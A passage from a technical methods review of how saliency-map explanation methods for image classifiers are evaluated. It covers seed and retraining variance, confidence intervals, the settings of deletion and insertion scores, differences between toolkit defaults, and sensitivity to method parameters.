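| 10 | ± 0.72 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | ± 0.47 | 0.76 to 1.5 |

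RISE's deletion score for VGG16 is 0.0980 ± 0.0025, so its interval is therefore 0.092 to 0.104, which includes LIME's score of 0.1014. For ResNet50, RISE's interval is 0.106 to 0.109, far from LIME's 0.1217, so three runs are enough to tell the two methods apart on that model.

In the pointing game, Petsiuk and colleagues read low SDs over three runs as a sign that RISE is robust to the randomness of its masks. For ResNet50 on PASCAL VOC07, they report an accuracy of 88.94% ± 0.61. With only three runs, the true SD could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.8 points, and the interval for the mean is 87.4% to 90.5%, which includes the 89.2% of a rival method, contrastive excitation backprop. RISE may well be robust, but showing this would take ten or more runs, which take little compute on a few hundred images.

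Reporting only the best of five runs overstates a method's performance by an average of 1.16 standard deviations.

### How much retraining changes the maps

Two networks with the same architecture, training data and accuracy can rely on different pixels. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) trained networks repeatedly, changing only the seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate. They then used a simple classifier to predict which of two networks each saliency map came from. If retraining made no difference to the maps, the classifier would be right half of the time.

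On MNIST, small convolutional networks reached 99.2% accuracy, with an SD of only 0.04 points across training seeds, but the simple classifier could still tell four of them apart by their SHAP maps with 97% to 98% accuracy. For DenseNet121 on chest X-rays, the reported values correspond to a classifier accuracy of about 83% with SHAP and 90% with Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients in its usual form draws no random numbers, so the differences between its maps come from retraining. For support vector machines, whose training leads to a single solution, the classifier's accuracy stayed close to 50%.

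A classifier can produce such dramatic figures from a tiny but consistent difference between two sets of maps. If one network always gave a corner pixel slightly more weight, the classifier could be right every time while the deletion scores hardly changed. Watson and colleagues found only weak correlations, 0.4 and −0.3, between the consistency of the maps and two measures of their quality. So maps can change a lot without their scores changing much, and a ranking of methods depends only on the scores.

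Vision transformers may be more sensitive to the training seed. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) sorts trained models into regimes it calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable. In one configuration, three training seeds on the same data distribution produced one model of each kind, so a comparison on any one of them would be a poor guide to the other two. By contrast, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) retrained ResNet50 and InceptionV3 and found that its correlations between maps, computed over whole sets of images, remained stable.

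Most of the remaining evidence comes from outside image classification. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that 40–60% of the most important units, such as words, differed between text models trained with different seeds. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) separates the training seed from the method seed. It explained predictions for 100 students in each of four online courses, using five seeds for the model and five for the explanation method. The training seed changed the importance scores a lot, while the method seed changed them much less, and hardly at all in two courses. With few samples, however, LIME's scores could change more with the method seed than with the training seed, so the effects of both are worth measuring.

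Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much different sources of randomness affect the accuracy of trained models, changing one source at a time, 200 times each, in five tasks. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and the starting weights generally caused less than half as much. When only the starting weights varied, the mean of 100 trainings was at best about as precise as the mean of two fully independent repetitions, because all 100 shared their data split and tuned settings. New training seeds should therefore change the order of the data, the random augmentation and, where possible, the split, as well as the starting weights.

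Retrained models should be about equally accurate, so that differences in accuracy don't confound the seed's effect on explanations. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) fine-tuned a text classifier 200 times on the same 8,000 texts, then compared explanations only among models whose accuracies did not differ significantly. An image study could do the same with far fewer models.

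### Pooling images across trained models: the wafer study

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, published in May 2026, trains four kinds of network three times each on maps of defects on silicon wafers and computes deletion scores on 198 test images per model. It then pools the 594 scores for each kind of network and computes a 95% bootstrap interval from 2,000 resamples. To account for variation between trained models, the last column below uses only the three model means for each kind of network and the factor of 2.5 from the table of runs.

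| Network and method | Means of the three models | Pooled interval | Interval over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221, 0.223, 0.188 | 0.192–0.231 | 0.162–0.259 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440, 0.413, 0.444 | 0.413–0.450 | 0.390–0.474 |
| ResNet18 variant, Grad-CAM | 0.486, 0.512, 0.485 | 0.474–0.515 | 0.456–0.532 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544, 0.514, 0.519 | 0.503–0.548 | 0.486–0.566 |

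The seeds are training seeds. The study does not specify whether they also change the test images, but a supplementary check suggests that they don't. The check keeps the 140 of 198 images that all four kinds of network classify correctly in their main run. That run uses seed 7 for Swin-Tiny and 42 for the others, so the test images must be the same for both seeds. If so, the 594 scores come from scoring the same 198 images three times.

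Pooling three models' scores on the same 198 images treats them as scores on 594 independent images. For DenseNet121, with an SD of 0.286, this gives an SE of 0.012. If the three models gave each image nearly the same score, the extra models would add almost no information about images, and the image part of the SE would be 0.286/√198, or 0.020. The part from variation between models is 0.016/√3, or 0.009. Added in quadrature, the two parts give an SE of 0.022, nearly twice the pooled SE. The understatement could get worse with more images per model. For three models with 10,000 images each and an image SD of 0.25, the pooled SE would be 0.0014, while the model part alone would still be 0.009.

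According to the paper, its intervals describe the pool of samples and do not replace an estimate over independently trained models. That caveat is correct and deserves more weight than the paper's claim that the intervals do not overlap, since even the printed intervals for ResNet18 and DenseNet121 overlap. ViT-Tiny with Attention Rollout still has a much lower deletion score than the other three under every calculation, at least with black replacement pixels.

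One Swin-Tiny training run, with seed 42, failed, reaching a balanced accuracy of only 23%, and the study replaced it with a run using seed 7. Its Swin-Tiny results therefore apply only to training runs that succeed. Replacing a failed run is reasonable if the paper reports it, as this one does, and it is better still to set the minimum accuracy in advance.

For a claim about these three particular models, it is enough to average each image's score over them and bootstrap the 198 averages. For a claim about models trained in this way, the resampling has to include the models:

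1. Score every trained model on the same images.
2. Draw as many models as there are, with replacement.
3. Draw the images with replacement, and use the same drawn images for every drawn model.
4. Compute the mean difference between the methods, and repeat 10,000 times.

Resampling models with replacement works badly when there are only three. The model with the lowest mean is drawn all three times in 1 of 27 resamples, or 3.7%, so the model part of a 95% interval cannot extend beyond the lowest and highest means. For DenseNet121 that would be 0.514 to 0.544, less than half the width of the interval in the table. With fewer than about ten models, it is better to compute one mean difference per model and apply the factors from the table of runs.

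The same study compares two saliency methods on ViT-Tiny. Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all 12 layers, and a simpler method uses only the last layer. The simpler method's deletion scores on the three models are 0.340, 0.401 and 0.359. If these are in the same seed order as the scores for Rollout, the differences are 0.119, 0.178 and 0.171, with a mean of 0.156 and an SD of 0.032. The interval for the mean difference runs from 0.08 to 0.24, so Rollout's lead holds across trainings, although its size is very uncertain with three models. This interval covers retraining on the same images, and new images would widen it a little.

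### Which seeds to vary for which claim

| Claim | Images | Method and metric seeds | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B on this fixed set of images with this network | All images in the set | Fresh for each image, at least 5 runs, preferably 10 | One |
| A beats B on new images of this kind with this network | Random sample | Fresh for each image, one run | One |
| A beats B on networks trained this way | Random sample, the same for every model | Fresh for each image and model | At least 5, preferably 10 |

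For a claim about the fixed set of images, the margin of error comes from the SD over runs. If neither method nor the score uses random numbers, one run gives the exact answer. For a claim about new images, the margin comes from the paired differences over images. This is the usual claim about a published ResNet50, and it needs no retraining as long as the paper names the exact weights. For a claim about a training procedure, the margin comes from the differences between models, plus the image term unless there are enough images to make it negligible.

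If a program uses the same masks for all images, the comparison on new images also needs several runs with different masks. The margin should then include both the SD over these runs and the SE over images.

Many research groups can't afford to train ten networks on ImageNet. They can still make a sound claim about a single trained model, and they can test how well the result holds across retrained models on a smaller data set, where retraining takes little compute. They should not present results from three method seeds on one model as evidence about variation between training runs.

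A complete report gives the kind of seed that varied, the number of seed values and what stayed fixed, as in "mean over 1,000 images; ± is the SD over five sets of RISE masks, with the same images and the same trained network".

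## Settings of the deletion and insertion scores

Two research groups can run the same saliency methods on the same images and network and still publish different deletion scores, because the score has at least seven settings of its own. Some only change the size of the scores, while others change which method ranks first.

### Replacement value and step size

The replacement value determines how much information is lost when a pixel is removed and where the curve ends. The RISE algorithm of Petsiuk and colleagues sets removed pixels to zero, which is black on the raw scale. But most programs first normalize the image by subtracting the data set's mean colour and dividing by its standard deviation. Zero is then the mean colour, which for ImageNet is a grey with RGB values of 124, 116 and 104 out of 255, and black is about −2. "Set to zero" can therefore refer to either black or the mean colour,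 and the two make for quite different tests.

Replacing pixels with black removes little from an object that is already black, such as the sheep in the RISE paper. A blurred copy keeps colours and rough shapes, so the classifier may stay fairly confident to the end of the curve. With random colours, the scores also depend on the range the colours are drawn from. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues used a setting called "random" that draws values between 0 and 1. If the program draws them after normalization, they cover less than a quarter of each colour's range, all of it lighter than average. This would be visible in a single altered image.

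The number of steps affects how accurately the score captures an early drop in probability. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and halves with every 3.5% of the pixels removed, so the true area under the curve is 0.045. With the trapezoid rule, 224 steps give 0.045, 20 steps give 0.049 and 10 steps give 0.059. For a slower drop with a true area of 0.179, 10 steps give 0.183, which is a smaller error, so coarse steps understate the better map's advantage. If two methods differ only in how they order the top 10% of the pixels, 10 steps give them the same score.

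The default number of steps varies widely between software packages. Xplique, a toolkit for explanation methods, uses 10 steps. Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, removes one pixel at a time, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels needs about 50,000 classifier runs. At 1,000 classifications per second, scoring one method on 1,000 images would take 14 hours, so most users will change that default and should report the value they use.

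Researchers can also remove square patches instead of single pixels, or stop early. The region version in Quantus removes 100 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, or 13% of a 224 × 224 image. In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) stop at 15% because heavily masked images tell them less about the network's normal behaviour. A catalogue of metrics by DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, also lists versions that remove pixels until the removed pixels account for a fixed share of the map's total importance. These versions use the map's values as well as their order, so they remove fewer pixels per step when the map concentrates its importance on a few pixels.

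### Probability, target class and starting score

Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the logit for "goldfish" is 12 and the other classes combined are equivalent to a single class with a logit of 2. If removing some pixels lowers the goldfish logit to 8, the probability only falls from 0.99995 to 0.998. The change is clear in a deletion curve of logits but barely visible in a curve of probabilities. The probability can also fall while the goldfish logit stays the same, because the logit for "lobster" has risen. Logits have no upper limit, so a few images with very large logits can dominate the mean.

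Quantus applies softmax by default. Xplique describes its score in terms of probability, but by default it uses the model's output unchanged, so the score is computed on logits if the network has no softmax layer. Gevaert and colleagues deliberately use logits.

Whatever the output, the target class must stay the same along the whole curve and match the class that the map explains. InterpretDL, another toolkit, always scores the class that the network ranks highest for the intact image, so if someone computes maps for the true class, every misclassified image gets a map for one class and a score for another.

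Some authors divide each curve by its starting probability, so that every image starts at 1. This can reverse a ranking, as two images are enough to show:

| | Starting probability | A | B | A divided | B divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| Image 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Mean | | 0.225 | 0.240 | 0.417 | 0.400 |

Lower is better, so A has the better mean on the raw scores and B has the better mean after division. A leads by 0.06 on the first image and B leads by 0.03 on the second, but division multiplies A's lead by 1.1 and B's by 3.3. The raw mean suits someone who cares how much probability the maps account for in total, while the divided mean gives every image the same starting value. However, division multiplies the errors of an image that starts at 0.05 by 20, which is a good reason to use the raw score by default.

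*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) divides by the highest point of the curve. This is riskier because all methods share the same starting point on an image, but not the same highest point. Suppose B's curve on the second image first climbs from 0.3 to 0.4 because the pixels B ranks highest were evidence against the class. This flaw in the map would improve B's score from 0.12/0.3 = 0.40 to 0.12/0.4 = 0.30.

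### Signed values and ties

Many methods give negative values to pixels that count against the class. If three pixels have values of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.8, sorting by signed value removes the 0.5 pixel first and the −0.8 pixel last. Sorting by absolute value removes the −0.8 pixel first, which should raise the class probability. Xplique therefore warns users not to take absolute values before computing either score, and Quantus keeps the signs by default.

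Gradient methods return one value for each of a pixel's three colour channels, and the user has to combine them. Values of 0.6, −0.6 and 0 average to zero, but their absolute values add up to 1.2, so the same pixel can count as unimportant or very important depending on how they are combined. InterpretDL adds up absolute values when a map has colour channels and keeps the signs when it doesn't. A table made with InterpretDL can therefore use absolute values for Integrated Gradients and signed values for Grad-CAM.

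Vandersmissen and Oramas set all negative values to zero before scoring. Those pixels are then tied, so some rule has to order them. Coarse maps also produce ties. If a program enlarges a 7 × 7 map without smoothing, each cell becomes a block of 1,024 tied pixels, and removing 224 pixels per step spreads one cell over four or five steps in whatever order the sorting routine uses. Gomez and colleagues describe a version that masks one map cell at a time, which avoids these ties but gives fine maps more steps than coarse ones. Breaking ties at random, with a recorded metric seed, treats all methods alike.

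InterpretDL deals with ties by removing every pixel strictly above a threshold, and it takes 20 thresholds from the map's percentiles. Pixels with the lowest value in the map therefore never disappear. If 42% of a map's pixels are zero and none are negative, the last nine of the 21 images are identical and still show 42% of the photograph. This gives the saliency method a worse deletion score than it would get if the run continued to a fully grey image.

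### Toolkit defaults

The table compares the published RISE algorithm with the default deletion score in three toolkits.

| Setting | Petsiuk and colleagues | Quantus | Xplique | InterpretDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | 0 | Black | 0 | Grey (127 of 255) |
| Step | N pixels, chosen by the user | 1 pixel | 10% of the image | 5% of the image; one patch for LIME |
| Output | Class probability | Probability | Model output as it comes | Probability |
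| Target class | Chosen by the user | Chosen by the user | Chosen by the user | Top class for the intact image |
| Map values | In the order the map gives | Signed | Signed | Absolute if the map has colour channels |
| Result | Area under the curve | The whole curve; area optional | One number for all images | Mean of the probabilities |

Defaults differ even within one toolkit. Another metric in Quantus replaces superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) with the mean instead of black. Quantus' *Getting Started* guide warns that normalization and the choice between signed and unsigned values can change results considerably.

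Descriptions don't always match the code either. According to its comments, InterpretDL "zeros out" the most important pixels, but the code sets them to grey. The Xplique documentation calls its result an area over the curve but adds that lower is better for deletion, which is true only of the area under the curve. Xplique also returns a single number for a whole batch, so computing paired differences requires calling it once per image.

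The last row of the table matters most for LIME. InterpretDL averages the probabilities, including the one for the intact image. On the steep curve from earlier, with a true area of 0.045, 20 steps give a mean of 0.068. A LIME map with 50 equal patches gets 50 steps, which lowers the mean to 0.054. LIME would then score 0.014 better than a method with 20 steps, even though the regions it removes are no more important. Giving every method the same number of altered images prevents this.

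For insertion, InterpretDL leaves out the fully grey starting image and adds the intact image at the end, even though the last step has often already restored nearly all of the image. This slightly raises every method's score, so InterpretDL insertion scores shouldn't appear in the same table as scores from other software.

### Images outside the training data

A classifier trained on whole photographs has probably never been given one with 40% of its pixels blacked out. Its output may fall because the picture is unlike those it was trained on, even if the evidence for the class is still there.

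Gomez and colleagues compared how a ResNet50 trained to recognize bird species represents altered and unaltered images. They took 100 test images, removed or restored parts in the order given by Grad-CAM++, and recorded the network's inner representation of each altered image. They then used UMAP, which plots representations as points on a flat chart, to compare these with the representations of 500 unaltered images. With 40% of the image blacked out, the points already lay far from those of the unaltered images. Blurring also moved the points away, but less far.

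The experiment shows that the network represents the altered images differently, but not that the deletion score ranks methods wrongly. Their representations should shift somewhat once the bird is gone, and distances on a UMAP chart only roughly reflect distances in the network.

The objection matters more when the methods being compared damage images in different patterns. Removing 10% of the pixels as scattered dots adds noise across the whole image, while removing one block of the same size leaves the rest clean. In tests by Vandersmissen and Oramas, methods with fine-grained maps tended to do well on deletion and badly on insertion, and methods with coarse maps did the opposite. When they blurred the maps (not the images) of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, insertion scores improved markedly and deletion scores got slightly worse. Blurring the maps did not change the network or the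 underlying gradients, so the grain of a map affects both scores.

One reply to the objection is to use a gentler replacement. Blurred pixels stay closer to natural images, but if the blur is weak, the object remains visible, and deleting the pixels that a good map ranks highest won't lower the probability much. Inpainting fills each hole with plausible content, so the picture looks natural. But if a goldfish's head is deleted, the inpainting program may well paint a new one, and the classifier then loses no evidence. The score also depends on what the program learned from its training data.

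Another option is to retrain the classifier. ROAR (Remove And Retrain), which Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, removes the highest-ranked pixels from the images, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information.

Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their benchmark because it trains a new network and so no longer tests the one that the maps explain. The new network can learn to use other parts of the image, and the shape or position of the removed regions may reveal the class. This seems to me a good reason not to use ROAR to measure faithfulness to a given network, though it still tests which pixels carry information about the label. ROAR also takes a lot of compute. Eight methods at five removal levels need 40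 training runs, and averaging over training seeds takes several times as many.

ROAD (Remove and Debias), which Rong and colleagues published in 2022, avoids retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the hole harder to see. Neighbours may be missing too, so the program solves one system of equations for all the missing pixels. In a single row with known values of 0.2 and 0.6 and three missing pixels between them, the solution before adding noise is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A large hole becomes a smooth patch, so the image still doesn't look like a natural photograph.

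ROAD in Quantus measures the network's accuracy at each step instead of a class probability. For a paired comparison, users need to save which images the network still gets right.

The grain of the map also affects ROAD scores. On ResNet50, Vandersmissen and Oramas report a ROAD score of 0.447 for SmoothGrad, the worst of eight methods (lower is better). After they blurred its maps, the score was 0.185, the third best. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients have the two worst ROAD scores in their results, although they group ROAD with deletion as a score that favours gradient methods. They also found correlations of 0.70 to 0.93 between ROAD and ordinary deletion, and they advise weighing ROAD's sounder basis against its longer running time.

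### How much the settings change the ranking

Published results seem to conflict on how much the settings affect rankings. Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that the effect is limited. They compared four versions each of insertion and deletion on ResNet50, using different replacement values and either single pixels or 9 × 9 regions. Rank correlations between versions ranged from 0.775 to 0.948 for insertion and from 0.872 to 0.966 for deletion. For deletion, using random noise instead of the mean colour hardly changed the rankings (a correlation of about 0.97), while using regions instead of pixels changed them more (about 0.89). For insertion, the choice between a blank and a blurred starting image had a larger effect than the choice between pixels and regions.

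Stassin and colleagues, however, found that the choice of replacement value can greatly change how saliency methods rank. They scored nine saliency methods and three dummy maps on 2,000 ImageNet images with four replacement values (black, white and two kinds of random value) and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. For deletion with single pixels, tau sometimes fell below 0.2, which means that about 40% of the pairs of maps swapped places. With patches of 14 × 14 pixels, tau stayed above 0.85.

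The two studies probably measured different things. Stassin and colleagues averaged each method's scores over the images and then correlated these averages across methods. Vandersmissen and Oramas appear to have correlated the scores of individual images within each method. Suppose that changing from grey to blurred pixels raises every RISE score by 0.1 and leaves Grad-CAM's scores unchanged. The correlation over images is then exactly 1 for both methods, although RISE may drop from first place to last. High correlations over images show that easy images stay easy, but checking whether the ranking holds requires comparing the methods.

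The same caution applies to the correlations of −0.64 to −0.72 that Vandersmissen and Oramas report between insertion and deletion scores. They interpret the negative sign as a conflict between the two scores, but they also explain it as high insertion scores occurring with low deletion scores. Since a high insertion score and a low deletion score are both good, that would be agreement. They don't make clear whether they had already reversed one of the scores, so the correlations are poor evidence for either conflict or agreement.

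Gomez and colleagues' results on bird photographs show a clearer conflict. Of six methods on ResNet50, Grad-CAM++ had the best deletion score (0.0161) but the fourth-best insertion score (0.21). Score-CAM, which weights activation maps by how much each one preserves the class score, was best on insertion (0.27) and second on deletion (0.0207). Gomez and colleagues also measured the correlation between a map's values and the drops in the output as the pixels disappear. RISE had the best correlation (0.57) but ranked fourth on deletion.

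Stassin and colleagues used random values, a Sobel filter (an edge detector) and a bright spot in the centre of the image as dummy maps. None of these maps uses the network, so a faithfulness score should rank all three near the bottom. On ResNet50, deletion ranked the random map well with both single pixels and patches, and none of the faithfulness scores they tried ranked all three dummies low for every network and data set. The random map probably did well with single pixels because it scatters the damage across the image. Together with the edge detector that did so well for Tomsett and colleagues, these results are a strong argument for including dummy maps in every comparison.

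### Errors or different questions

Shanklin and colleagues argue that when two settings produce different winners, it is often a mistake to look for the correct one. They distinguish three sources of disagreement: people may mean different things by faithfulness, share a meaning but make it precise in different ways, or measure the same precise quantity with different errors. They rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and conclude that the differences are mostly of the second kind. Requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't determine which claim it makes.

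Insertion and deletion fit this description well. For example, a photograph might show two goldfish, each filling 10% of the image, and a classifier might return 1 if at least two thirds of either fish is visible and 0 otherwise. One saliency map ranks all the left fish's pixels first, then the right fish's. Another alternates between the two fish, pixel by pixel.

| | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
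|---|---|---|---|
| One fish after the other | 0.933 | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| Alternating | 0.867 | 0.067 | 0.80 |

The first map scores better on insertion because the left fish alone restores the output after 6.7% of the pixels are inserted. The map that alternates between the fish scores better on deletion because it damages both at once. Both scores are valid, but insertion is suited to finding what is enough for the classifier to label the image a goldfish, and deletion to finding what the classifier needs.

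Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement value is a matter of meaning or of measurement error, because that depends on the use. Their main case is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so they argue for comparing the applicant with someone just above the approval threshold. By the same reasoning, a map that explains why a scan shows a tumour might call for healthy tissue as the replacement instead of black. Their argument is conceptual and they ran no experiments on images, so we can't infer from it how many of the conflicts in published tables come from differences in meaning. Some clearly don't, because giving LIME more steps than its rivals, or never removing the lowest-ranked pixels, doesn't reflect a different idea of faithfulness.

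Stefan Blücher, Johanna Vielhaben and Nils Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tried to remove the dependence on the replacement value. They tested 40 replacement strategies, from the mean colour to inpainting with diffusion models, and found that the usual scores gave contradictory rankings. To fix this, they take the area under the curve when the least relevant pixels are removed first and subtract the area when the most relevant are removed first. They report consistent rankings across the 40 strategies.

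Removing the least relevant pixels first produces the same pictures, in reverse order, as starting from a fully replaced image and inserting the most relevant pixels first. The area for least-relevant-first removal minus the area for most-relevant-first removal therefore equals insertion minus deletion, if both use the same replacement. A gentle replacement raises both areas, but much of the increase cancels in the difference. A random pixel order has the same expected area in both directions, so its expected difference is zero for any replacement value.

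The combined score is a good addition to a comparison, but it can hide a real difference, as in the goldfish example, where both maps get 0.80. A comparison should also report the insertion and deletion scores separately.

### Rerunning the comparison under other settings

The maps don't change when the settings of the score do, so a rerun costs only the scoring. The following procedure keeps the choice of settings from deciding the winner unnoticed:

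1. Before scoring any test image, choose a primary setting that fits the question, and write down all seven choices. Give the replacement value as a colour on the raw scale.
2. Choose two or three alternatives that each change one thing. If the primary setting uses the mean colour, 224 pixels per step and probabilities, good alternatives are blurred pixels, patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and logits.
3. Add a random map, with a fresh seed for each image, and an edge detector. For coarse methods, also add a random 7 × 7 grid enlarged in the same way as the Grad-CAM map, because a pixel-level random map damages the image in a different pattern.
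4. Run every map on the same images under every setting, and save the logits of all classes at each step.
5. Compute the paired differences and their intervals separately for each setting.
6. Report every ranking, including those in which the favoured method loses.

Saving the logits makes it possible to compare several alternative scores without running the model again, because probabilities, accuracy and scores divided by the starting score can all be computed from them. For 1,000 images, 1,000 classes and 225 points on the curve, the logits take up about 0.9 gigabytes per method.

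Averaging the ranks over the settings would hide how a method's rank changes between them, because a method that comes first under one setting and fifth under another would look the same as one that comes third under both. If method A beats method B under all the settings, the paper can say so without correcting for the number of settings, because each added setting makes the claim harder to meet. If A wins under only some settings, the claim should name them, and if they were chosen after seeing the results, the paper should apply Holm's correction.

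If a dummy map beats a real method, researchers should explain why before interpreting the rest of the ranking. If the pixel-level random map beats a real method but the coarse random grid does badly, scattered damage is the likely cause, and patches are the better primary setting for the next study. Switching the primary setting in the current study would mean choosing it after seeing the results, so the original ranking should stay in the table, with the dummy map above the methods it beat.

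## Settings and software of the methods compared

Unlike the settings of a score, the settings of a saliency method change the maps, so a name such as "LIME" in a results table refers to only one of the method's many possible configurations.

### What the main settings do

| Method | Setting | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Layer | Earlier layers have a finer grid but respond more to edges and textures than to whole objects |
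| Integrated Gradients | Baseline (the image where the path starts) | Pixels that match the baseline get a value of zero |
| Integrated Gradients | Steps along the path | Too few steps misjudge pixels whose gradient changes quickly |
| SmoothGrad | Noise level | Too little leaves the grain of plain gradients; too much drowns the object |
| SmoothGrad | Noisy copies | More copies give a smoother map |
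| LIME | Superpixels | Fewer superpixels mean larger patches with one value each |
| LIME | Samples | Fewer samples make the values noisier |
| RISE | Mask grid | A finer grid can pick out smaller parts but needs more masks |
| RISE | Masks | Fewer masks make the map blotchier |

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, the fully black pixels of the black sheep in the RISE paper get zero, even if the classifier relies heavily on them. If the baseline is the mean colour, a grey, pixels of that grey get zero instead.

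The number of steps matters most when the gradient is concentrated near the start of the path. Suppose a pixel's gradient at a fraction $\alpha$ of the path is $20e^{-20\alpha}$, which averages 1 over the path. With 20 steps, taking the gradient at the start of each step gives 1.58, while the trapezoid rule gives 1.08. With 100 steps, they give 1.10 and 1.003. Novello and colleagues used the trapezoid rule because it is more accurate. A quick way to check the result is to add up the values of all pixels, which should equal the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline.

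For RISE, an object that fills four cells of the 7 × 7 grid is fully visible in about one mask in 16, or 500 of 8,000. On a 14 × 14 grid, the same object fills 16 cells and is fully visible in only one mask in 65,536, so the map mostly reflects how the classifier reacts to fragments of the object. LIME has a similar problem. With 1,000 samples, its linear model has 20 samples per weight for 50 superpixels, but fewer than seven for 150.

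### How far the scores move

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured the effect of several such settings. They used GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and a version of each trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image, with 1,735 ImageNet validation images that all four networks classified correctly. They changed one setting at a time, recomputed the maps and scored them. These are their results for the ordinary ResNet50:

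| Method | What varied | Insertion: mean (SD) | Deletion: mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 50 to 800 noisy copies | 0.201 (0.039) | 0.234 (0.045) |
| Occlusion | Patch width of 52 to 54 pixels | 0.596 (0.023) | 0.258 (0.017) |
| Occlusion | Patch width of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.485 (0.149) | 0.234 (0.089) |
| LIME | Random seed | 0.722 (0.042) | 0.180 (0.028) |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Random seed | 0.618 (0.056) | 0.206 (0.052) |

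Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest area that lowers the class probability when blurred. The SDs in this table measure how much a single image's score varies over the values tried, averaged over the images. They are not SDs over images or SEs.

Patch width has by far the largest effect. Meaningful Perturbation leads occlusion on insertion by 0.13 when occlusion's score is averaged over the five widths from 5 to 53 pixels, but by only 0.02 when the patches are about 53 pixels wide.

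No single patch width suits every photograph. Bansal and colleagues pasted a tennis ball onto a black background at two sizes. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5 to 29 pixels gave blank maps because they never hid enough of the ball to change the output. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches gave a highlighted area bigger than the ball.

The paper's abstract states that average scores do not reflect this sensitivity. That is a fair description of random seeds, whose effects mostly cancel over 1,735 images, but not of every setting. Bansal and colleagues computed the mean insertion score for each value of a setting. The SD of these means was 130.5 times as large when they changed LIME's number of superpixels as when they changed its seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, the SD was 16.6 times as large for the blur radius as for the seed, and 74 times as large for the number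 of optimization steps.

These ratios depend on the number of images. If the seed affects each image independently, the 130.5 would be about 31 with 100 images.

The effect of a setting also depends on the network. SmoothGrad maps made with 100 to 800 copies had an average similarity to the 50-copy map of 0.79 on the ordinary ResNet50 and 0.98 on the adversarially trained one (1 means identical). Meaningful Perturbation's maps settled after about 10 steps on the adversarially trained ResNet50, but could still change after the default 300 on the ordinary one. A researcher who finds that a setting is harmless on one network therefore can't assume that it is harmless on another.

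Newer results suggest that some settings of gradient methods hardly affect average scores. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) ran Integrated Gradients on ResNet50 with 50 and 100 steps and scored both on 565 ImageNet images. The share of the map's weight inside the object was 0.507 with 50 steps and 0.510 with 100, and the pixel-removal scores were just as close. Accuracy in the pointing game rose from 60.4% to 63.5%. This may be chance, but the pointing game score depends on a single pixel, so small changes in a map affect it more.

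### A grid that cannot win both scores

Novello and colleagues proposed a method based on the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It hides random cells of a grid and measures how strongly the classifier's output depends on whether each cell is visible. They tried several grids on MobileNetV2 with 1,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged the scores over 27 runs with different numbers of samples and ways of drawing them:

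| Grid | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0.402 | 0.097 |
| 9 × 9 | 0.354 | 0.092 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.340 | 0.090 |

In this table, a finer grid improves deletion but worsens insertion. Novello and colleagues explain that deletion removes the decisive pixels sooner when the map is sharp, while insertion also restores useful context when the map is spread out. The occlusion results of Bansal and colleagues fit this explanation. On both ordinary networks, patches about 53 pixels wide scored better on insertion and worse on deletion than the average over all five widths.

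The change in insertion score is large enough to alter HSIC's ranking. In the main comparison of 11 methods on MobileNetV2, a score of 0.402 would put HSIC second and 0.340 would put it sixth. On deletion, the finest of the three grids would put it second and the coarsest would tie it for third. The main comparison used a 7 × 7 grid for both HSIC and RISE, which is reasonable because it doesn't favour either method's resolution. Someone who picked the grid separately for each score could claim second place on both, although no single HSIC map would rank second on both.

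### One name, several programs

Two implementations of the same method can differ in more than their default settings. Bansal and colleagues and *Playing the Network Backward* both use LIME with up to 1,000 samples. Bansal and colleagues divide the image into 50 superpixels in their main test and hide them by painting them grey. *Playing the Network Backward* uses 80 superpixels and fills each hidden one with its own mean colour. This hardly changes an evenly orange patch of a goldfish, so this version will tend to rate the patch as unimportant.

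Occlusion settings vary just as much. Bansal and colleagues moved the patch three pixels at a time, which gives 66 × 66 positions for a 29-pixel patch. Novello and colleagues set both the patch width and the step to one seventh of the image width, which gives 7 × 7 positions.

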